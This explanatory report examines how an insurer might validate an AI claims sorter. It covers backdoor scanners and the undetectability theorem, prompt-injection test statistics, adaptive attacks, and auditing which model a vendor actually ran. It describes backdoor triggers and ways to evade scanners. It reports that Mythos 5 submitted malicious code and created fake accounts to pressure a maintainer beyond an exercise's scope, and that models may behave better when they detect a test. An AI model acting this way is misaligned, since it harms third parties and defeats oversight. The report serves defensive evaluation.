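Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one layer of defence and says it works best on backdoors with fixed responses, such as one that always produces "routine". But the scanner needs the model files, so the insurer can't use it on its vendor's model. For the sorter, the insurer should probably scan the original download before fine-tuning, because the finished sorter returns only a label, and a drop in the variety of its answers would reveal little.

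### Harder triggers and more false alarms

The memory leak the scanner depends on may be much weaker when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and short outputs, so it was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers from a model's internal workings, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

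For *ToxScreen*, the broadest test of language models so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion weights. The inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. One backdoor, which closely resembles the insurer's, makes a safety classifier label a harmful message "safe" when the message contains the word "pls".

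The simplest method worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three other search methods, all more sophisticated, never found it.

A buyer could do even less than this, because the researchers included the trigger in the list and put every candidate in the right position. The buyer would have to try the whole vocabulary, which often exceeds 32,000 tokens, and could not search this way for a phrase as long as the sorter's.

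False alarms were a serious problem too. In one backdoored classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the misleading candidates by measuring how strongly each one suppressed the internal mechanism behind the normal behaviour, but they still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

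### The undetectability theorem

Better detectors will find more backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In the paper's setting, a customer pays someone else to train a classifier. An honest trainer delivers a classifier h, but a dishonest one delivers another, g, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input so that g gives the opposite answer. For example, a bank's loan model might approve any application if the applicant changes the last few digits of the requested amount in the right way.

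The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(g) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(h) = "backdoored"]| ≤ negl(n)

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which sets the size of the problem. The term negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. In practice, this means no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing.

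The theorem has two main parts, which differ in what the inspector may see. If the inspector can only send queries, a dishonest trainer can backdoor any model. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest and, if so, changes the answer. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The insurer can only query its vendor's model, so no number of test queries can rule out such a backdoor.

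An inspector with the weights might notice the signature checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues built another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with all the weights and the training data. It works for random Fourier features, a training method that begins by drawing many random numbers. The dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern but otherwise follows the method exactly. Telling them from ordinary random numbers would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a similar result for a simple neural network, under a different assumption.

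*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this stronger result applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. It doesn't cover the insurer's sorter, because large pre-trained models have many layers and their weights follow no such distribution. Researchers later extended the idea to language models, but only with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

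The theorem also does not imply that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably fail their definition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since proved a related result for attacks in which the secret enters a model only through the labels of its training examples. An inspector with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and reconstruct the rule that sets off the backdoor. This is consistent with the 2022 theorem, in which the trainer tampers with the model or its random numbers. But the method is little help before a purchase, because the insurer would need hundreds of emails already sorted by whether they set off the backdoor, which it would normally have only after a fraud investigation.

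The theorem also does not rule out disabling a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training process, including its random numbers, or adding random noise to each input. The insurer might paraphrase every email before sorting it, which would usually remove a fixed trigger phrase but not a trigger based on a topic.

### The cryptographic results of 2026

A fast algorithm for lattice problems would undermine the proof for random Fourier features, and several apparent threats to the proof appeared in 2026. In one case, Daniel Simon claimed to have found a quantum algorithm, but three other researchers showed in August that it could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

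On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier ones on very large lattices with a special algebraic structure. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the company found no new attack on lattices without this structure. The 2022 proof relies on lattices in general, so the algorithm doesn't affect it. Three other papers in the same release increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who wrote the 2022 proof with three others, called the attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

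OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The refutation also led to somewhat faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, but these attacks are still far too slow to meet the theorem's definition of an efficient test. The result for inspectors who can only send queries is safer still because, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, it needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

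The theorem therefore holds. Even if someone broke its assumptions, that would not help the insurer much, because the insurer needs to find ordinary backdoors rather than cryptographic ones.

### What a flagged model means

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. For 100,000 models the results would be:

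| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the flagged models are clean. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, and if it is lower than one in 1,000, an even smaller share of the flags will be correct. A flag alone therefore does not justify accusing a supplier.

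A flag from the scan can still be a good reason to choose another model. Among the models that pass, about one in 9,500 has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. If the insurer has several equally good models to choose from, wrongly rejecting one in 20 clean models matters very little. It matters much more when only one model does the job, or when the insurer has already spent months fine-tuning the rejected model.

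A scanner that returns a suspected trigger phrase is much more useful than one that returns only a score, because the insurer can add the phrase to 500 emails and see whether the labels change. This test would quickly expose most false alarms. If the phrase does change labels from suspicious to routine, the insurer shouldn't use the model, even if nobody planted the behaviour.

### Scanning as a condition of purchase

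If a contract requires a clean scan, attackers can run the scanner themselves and adjust a backdoored model until it passes before publishing it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) observed that few studies considered attackers who expect a scan. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, which would make it harder to find.

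Such precautions may have drawbacks for the attacker. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to behave internally like a clean copy on ordinary inputs. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative usually still worked, but those that disabled refusals mostly failed, and the models with eight billion weights lost much of their general ability. It would be useful to know whether every way of evading a scanner has similar drawbacks.

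Buyers would need results from a blind test before making a scan compulsory. The attackers in that test should have the scanner and time to work around it. An independent body could keep the models secret, as NIST did for TrojAI. The test should use models of the sizes that companies buy, with backdoors triggered by long phrases and topics as well as single words. Some backdoors should change a label rather than produce an obviously hostile sentence.

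The test would also need many more clean models. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 90% of them, the false alarm rate must be below about 0.09% for most flags to be correct. To be 95% confident of that, testers would have to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, whereas Microsoft's study scanned only 13. The 3,300 should include many honestly fine-tuned models, since suppliers would submit models of that kind.

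For a model available only through an API, the vendor would have to run the scan itself or give an auditor access to the weights. The buyer would also need evidence that the scanned model was the one answering its queries.

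## Whether testing predicts behaviour under attack

No scan can rule out a backdoor, so the insurer also has to attack its own claims sorter and count the failures. Such tests are useful for comparing models and for showing that an update has made one worse. They are much less reliable for predicting behaviour under attack, because a real attacker keeps adjusting after the test ends and some recent models may behave better when they detect a test.

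### Building a test

A security test starts with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The sorter's attacker is a dishonest claimant who wants a suspicious claim labelled "routine". The claimant can send any email but can't see the weights or the label, and has to guess the label from how quickly the money arrives.

The testers then build an attack set. They might take 500 suspicious claims that the sorter currently flags and rewrite each one to look routine. Each rewritten email must still make the same claim, because a fraudster gains nothing from an email that no longer asks for money.

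A scoring rule defines success. For the sorter, an attack succeeds if the label is "routine". For an assistant with tools, testers have to check what the assistant did. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, give each complete run a score s of 1 if it carried out the attacker's task and 0 if it didn't. The attack success rate over n runs is

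ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

They also measure how often the assistant completes the user's own task, with and without an attack. The insurer needs similar figures, since a sorter that sent every email to the fraud team would be useless even though its attack success rate would be zero.

The insurer should set the pass mark before the test, based on what a failure costs, and should allow for chance variation in the results. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%, it can accept at most 16 failures in 500 emails. A sorter with 25 failures would not pass, even though its measured rate is exactly 5%.

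Testers should repeat the test after every change to the model, its instructions or the software around it. They also need to keep some attacks secret, because developers who train on every attack can produce a model that passes without being any safer. Published attack sets similarly become less useful over time. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced one benchmark because its Claude models had almost reached the top score.

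### Limited changes and open-ended attacks

For some classifiers, testers can prove that no change up to a given size alters the answer to a particular input. Researchers call this certified robustness. Suppose a claims email has 40 words, each with five acceptable synonyms, and the attacker may replace at most two of them. That allows 19,701 versions, including the original, and a program can run them all through the sorter. If every version gets the same label, the insurer has proved that no such attack changes the label of that email. If the attacker may replace ten words, there are more than 8 × 10¹⁵ versions, too many to try.

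Images need a different method because their pixel values can change in tiny steps. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely moves this cloud of noisy copies, so most of them still get the same answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

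R = σ × z(p)

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, z is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all of them.

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify correct answers for 71% of the images in a standard photograph test, against changes of size up to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, would move each colour value by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. The attackers who fooled the commercial phishing detector cropped and masked whole regions, so a certificate like this would not have covered their changes.

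Language models have no comparable limit on what an attacker may change. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁴⁵⁰ forms, and a hostile message need not resemble a legitimate one. Testers can only try a sample of attacks and estimate the success rate.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the sorter withstands 3,000 independent attacks. If each had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

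p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

The same calculation for other numbers of tests gives these worst cases:

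| Attacks withstood, with no failures | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance with 10 tries | With 100 tries | With 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The true chances may be far lower, but the test can't rule out chances this high. To keep the attacker's worst-case chance below 5%, the insurer needs about 58 clean tests for every try the attacker gets. Reducing the number of tries is often cheaper. For example, the insurer can send a claim to a clerk when someone submits it for the third time.

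All of this assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of what real attackers will send, and nobody has such a sample. Public competitions probably come closer than a single team can, because many people attack at once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large prompt injection competition, with co-authors from the security firm Gray Swan, several AI developers, and the British and American government testing bodies.

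The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from one try that helps with the next. A fraudster whose first claim goes to investigators will change the wording, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. In that case the 0.1% limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. The limit no longer holds once the insurer retrains the sorter.

### Published injection rates

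Some vendors now report how often prompt injection succeeds after repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results in which strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The model probably resisted some attacks almost every time and gave way to others quickly. The averages don't show this variation, and a company's own use of the model may be exposed to the attacks that succeed quickly.

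The setting in which a model is used can affect whether attacks succeed more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

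Newer models do much better. These are the rates for a benchmark in the documentation Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
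| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not given | 20.0% |

Anthropic has an interest in these numbers, but it built the benchmark with Gray Swan and with the British and American testing bodies. According to TechFeed, the benchmark covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks. An attacker who studies one model closely might succeed more often than one who uses attacks from a general collection. Even at a 2% rate, someone who made 15 attempts against each of 100 similar companies would expect to succeed at about two.

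The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is an improvement, but even if the scenarios were independent, the result would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3%.

Buyers have to compare vendors' own reports carefully. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic publishes results from campaigns of up to 200 attempts, in which an automated attacker learns as it goes, while OpenAI has emphasised resistance to attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety rules). To compare two vendors, buyers have to ask for results from the same attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards.

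### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses attacks chosen in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended model responds and revises the attack. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 fairly consistently shows that static tests overstate safety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of the 12 defences it examined withstood strong adaptive attackers.

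He and colleagues measured the gap between static and adaptive prompt injection attacks. On one small open model, the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive tests covered only 40, which the researchers had picked because they were vulnerable. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of cases. Both models were also far smaller than the ones vendors sell.

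The same study included input filters, which are separate classifiers that check text for hostile instructions before it reaches the main model. One of them, PIGuard, was among the strongest defences in the static tests, but adaptive attacks on these defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. An input filter learns from known attacks, and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in a way that resembles none of them.

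*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the highest plausible leak rate would be 0.02%, but many were based on earlier ones, so the real limit is higher.

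The filter's task was easier than it would be at many companies because the testers knew which secrets it had to block. An insurer could use such a filter to keep bank account numbers out of an assistant's replies, but not to catch a wrong label from the sorter, because "routine" is an allowed output.

Some researchers now limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and claims robustness only against static attacks. The paper also reports an adaptive attack that mostly made no progress, but does not count this as a success because the attacking tool may have failed to learn. A buyer should apply the same standard when a vendor reports that a red team (a group hired to attack the system) found nothing. The vendor should show that the same team could break a model with known weaknesses.

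### Models that recognise a test

Every result so far depends on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

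The incident was not an attack on Mythos 5, since nobody had manipulated it, but AISI's follow-up work is relevant to anyone who validates models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a simulated replay of the incident. The researchers gave each model a summary of the work up to the attack, added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, while Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never did.

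The researchers also asked the models whether the attack would harm a real person. Mythos 5 often said yes in the same circumstances in which it attacked. Most of the other models showed some version of this mismatch, though for several it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Validators therefore can't test a model's behaviour by asking it what it would do.

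In a larger test, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
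| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

The later Claude models misbehaved less in tests than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had become better behaved or just better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often.

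Suppose a model never attacks in 300 test runs, but it recognises the test in 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 runs are then evidence of how it behaves in use, so the highest plausible attack rate is 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 runs would imply. The 90% is a made-up figure. A validator can't simply correct the result, because nobody knows how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

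Tests can also overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it believed that nobody could get hurt, in which case the 32% would be too high for real use. But a model can also mistake real use for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did when it called real people simulated. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. AISI therefore advises testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation, which seems right for a security test.

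Anthropic's own results are similar. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In a simulation of a separate incident, Anthropic found that two newer models did harm less often, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic was cautious about applying this finding to the real world.

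More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment in which an AI agent in a sealed test environment worked out which organisation was running it, despite precautions. The insurer's sorter is easier to test realistically because it reads one email at a time. The insurer can have several people write test emails, so that the emails don't share a style, then mix them into the real mailbox and stop any resulting payments before they go out.

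### What validators can still use

Validators can argue that a test doesn't have to predict the exact rate of successful attacks to be useful. If attacks succeed ten times as often against one model as against another in testing, the first model will probably also be more vulnerable to a different attacker. Rankings are less reliable when the success rates are close, such as 2.0% and 2.6%, or when only one of the models recognises that it is being tested.

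Tests are most useful for detecting regressions, meaning changes for the worse. Suppose the sorter fails on 25 of 500 hostile emails before a monthly retraining and on 40 afterwards. If the testers used a different set of emails each time, chance could produce a gap that large about one time in 18. If they used the same emails both times, and the sorter newly failed on 20 and newly passed on five, chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 250. The insurer can hold back the update without knowing how many fraudsters would have exploited it.

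A company can also use test results to decide what a model may do and how much containment it needs. Based on the figures for Opus 4.6, it might let the model work unattended in a restricted coding environment but require approval for consequential actions through a graphical interface. But the company may also treat a high score as a reason to remove these limits, and then an error in the test does more damage.

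### FRAME's risk scores

Managers often want a single number for each threat. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a method that scores attacks on a model from 0 to 10. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about how easily a particular attacker could reach the model and how much harm would follow. FRAME then looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published research. For an attack that needs no physical access, the score is

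S = 10 × F × r × I

where F is feasibility, r is the success rate and I is impact, each between 0 and 1. Feasibility starts as the product of several scores, so an attack that depends on many unlikely conditions ranks low. FRAME then rescales the result against the other attacks. The printed formula for impact gets smaller as the harm gets worse, but the text describes the opposite, so the intended formula is presumably

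I = 1 − (1 − i₁) × (1 − i₂) × …

with one i for the severity of each kind of harm.

In one example, a shopping site uses a model to rank customer reviews, and the attacker poses as a buyer. Repeatedly rewording a review until it ranks highly was the top threat, scoring 5.984. Attacks that slowed the system down scored at most 2.849. The owners agreed with this order because they expected to notice delays quickly.

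The scores are only as reliable as the success rates behind them, which FRAME takes from the literature, not from tests of the owner's model. A language model extracted these rates from the papers, with an average accuracy score of 0.8 on the 50 records that the researchers checked. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so FRAME has less evidence for a system that reads emails.

The insurer could put its own test result into the formula instead. Suppose feasibility is 0.8, impact is 0.9 and 5% of disguised emails fool the sorter. The score is about 0.4, which looks negligible. But if a fraudster can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92% and the score rises to 6.6. The insurer has to decide whether the score should cover a single attempt or a series of them before anyone compares it with a threshold.

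FRAME can also estimate the effect of a defence, but its method seems to count the attack's success rate twice. It multiplies the original score, which already includes a success rate, by the rate after the defence. If the defence cut the rate from 60% to 30%, the score should halve from 5.984 to 2.992, but FRAME would give 1.795.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including a malware classifier for email. After seeing FRAME's answers, three specialists rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. Nobody compared FRAME's scores with later attacks. FRAME is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but there is no evidence that a system with a score of 6 suffers more successful attacks than one with a score of 3.

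### Comparing scores with later attacks

To find out whether tests predict behaviour under attack, researchers would have to record scores before deployment and count successful attacks afterwards. They could recruit companies with similar systems, such as insurers that sort claims with a language model, and run the same static and adaptive tests on each. Nobody should see the scores until the study ends, because a company with a poor score would add safeguards and make the test look wrong.

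The study would also have to count attacks that the companies would otherwise miss, using random checks of "routine" claims with some fraudulent ones planted among them. It would need to record how often each system was attacked, since even a weak model will have a clean record if nobody targets it.

A study of whether test scores predict successful attacks would not need an enormous sample. If 20% of systems with poor scores were successfully attacked in a year, compared with 5% of those with good scores, a study with about 75 systems in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If investigators noticed only half of the successful attacks, the study would need about 160 systems in each group for the same chance.

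Developers could do something similar for AI agents, using their own records. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a forecast of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI made by simulating its internal coding traffic. A developer could publish such a forecast before release and the observed rate six months later. If models that did well in tests misbehaved about as often in use as other models, buyers would have good reason to ignore test scores and rely on containment.

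## Whether an auditor can establish which model ran and what it did

A test score applies only to the model that was tested. If an auditor investigates a run of bad decisions at the insurer in October, the auditor has to find out whether the model that made them was the one the validators approved in the spring, and exactly what it did. Identifying the model is fairly easy if it runs on the insurer's own servers, but much harder if a vendor runs it. Recording the model's actions is mostly ordinary engineering, but the record is of little use if nobody reads it.

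### Why a customer can't hash a vendor's model

Each time the insurer's server checks the claims sorter's weight file, it can log the file's hash. The vendor of the file-summarising model sends only text. The vendor could attach a hash to every answer, but a server can send the hash of one model while running another.

A vendor may have innocent reasons for switching models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes vendors that save money by quantising the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, or that reroute requests to another version when their servers are busy. Vendors also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens. In all these cases, the customer's test results describe a model it is no longer using.

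### Comparing answers with a reference model

If the model has open weights, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the vendor's. Cai and colleagues found that simple comparisons miss quantisation. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of a model distinguished original from quantised text with 49–52% accuracy, no better than guessing. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores; one large Llama model scored 78.2% on a standard exam before quantisation and 77.8% after. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a vendor can override that answer with a hidden instruction.

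A statistical test that compares two whole sets of answers had some success with larger models, but a vendor could defeat it by sending only 20% of requests to a quantised version of the model. The test then raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a more sensitive test:

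1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the vendor, once each.
2. The auditor's own copy answers each prompt 100 times.
3. A program scores every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its words fall.
4. The program ranks the vendor's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures how far they depart from an even spread:

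W = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Here n is the number of prompts, rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is the value that rank would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. A large W means the models probably differ.

The researchers varied the share of requests that went to the wrong model from none to all. These are the average detection rates over that range, for models with three to nine billion weights:

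| What the vendor changed | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Added a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules | 86–90% |
| Cut the weights to 4 bits | 39–64% |
| Cut the weights to 8 bits | 5–13% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, the test rarely detected 8-bit versions of the model. That may not matter much to an insurer, since a change too small to detect in the answers often has little effect on them. It matters more if the original model only just passed validation.

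The researchers also tried the test on commercial services. For a small Llama model, it found a difference from the reference copy in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another, compared with 9% when the researchers ran the same model on a different chip. These results don't prove that either provider substituted a model, because different software or settings can also change the answers. An older test flagged one service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the rate fell to 21%.

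Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a vendor that knew how it worked. A bigger problem for the insurer is that the test needs a copy of the model, and the insurer's vendor doesn't publish its weights. Without the weights, the insurer could still save several hundred answers when it approves the model and compare them each month with new answers to the same prompts. This could reveal a large change but not its cause, so contractual notice of updates would still be useful.

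### Replaying an answer

An auditor who has the weights may not be able to confirm which model ran by running the same prompt again. Cai and colleagues tried this on 100 prompts, with the model set to always choose the most likely token, and none of the commercial services' answers exactly matched their own.

The cause is the same rounding problem that makes training hard to repeat. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers.

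Developers can remove the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens quickly, recomputes them in a fixed order and releases them only after this check. If it finds a mismatch, it goes back and continues from the corrected token. But services often run a model on several kinds of chip with different software, so an auditor usually needs a method that tolerates small differences.

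The method in *DiFR* uses the way a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can regenerate them. For token i the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is the random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The auditor then computes

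δ = z(token the auditor's copy would choose) − z(token the vendor sent)

When the tokens match, as more than 98% normally do, δ is zero. Rounding occasionally produces a small positive δ, while a different model tends to produce larger or more frequent positive values. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares it with the average from honest runs. The check takes less compute than the original run because the auditor can feed the finished answer through the model in a single pass.

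Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three open models. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished 4-bit versions from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method had trouble detecting the smallest changes to one model when honest runs came from different chips. *TAO* (2025) takes a related approach and sets an allowed error for each mathematical operation.

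The insurer could use such a method to confirm that its server ran the approved sorter. The sorter returns only a label for each email. If that label is a single token, collecting 5,000 tokens would take 5,000 emails, or half a month's mail. The check would probably need more emails than that, because a label is far more predictable than ordinary text and so gives less evidence of which model produced it.

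*DiFR* includes a faster variant in which the vendor also sends a compressed sample of the model's activations. Two tokens are then enough to detect a 4-bit version of the model. The activations show that the model processed the text but not that it wrote it, because a vendor could run text from any source through the right model and send the resulting activations.

These checks work best against a vendor that changes the model for everyone. If a vendor, or an intruder on its servers, used a different model for one request in 1,000, an auditor who replayed 200 random requests would have only an 18% chance of picking an affected one. The auditor also needs access to the weights.

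### How hardware attestation works

Hardware can tie an answer to a model without giving the customer the weights. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that other software on the machine, including the operating system, should not be able to read or change. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, published by Anthropic, explains that encryption alone isn't enough because the chip needs the unencrypted weights and prompt to compute an answer.

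The Weight Custody Manifest is a draft format for controlling who can unlock a model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* described it in September 2026. Suppose a developer lets the insurer run a confidential model on the insurer's own servers, so that claims files never leave the building:

1. The developer encrypts the weights. It then writes a manifest that identifies them and lists the software allowed to run them. The developer and a custodian, which looks after the key, both sign the manifest.
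2. The insurer's server starts the software in the protected area, and the chip measures it. The measurement is essentially a hash of the software.
3. The custodian's key service sends a random challenge that is valid only once.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with the challenge and a temporary public key that belongs to the running software.
5. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's keys, and the measurement against the manifest. It also checks that the challenge is fresh and that nobody has revoked the approval.
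6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only that running software can read it.
7. The software has to renew its permission regularly. If it fails to, it must stop answering and delete the key.

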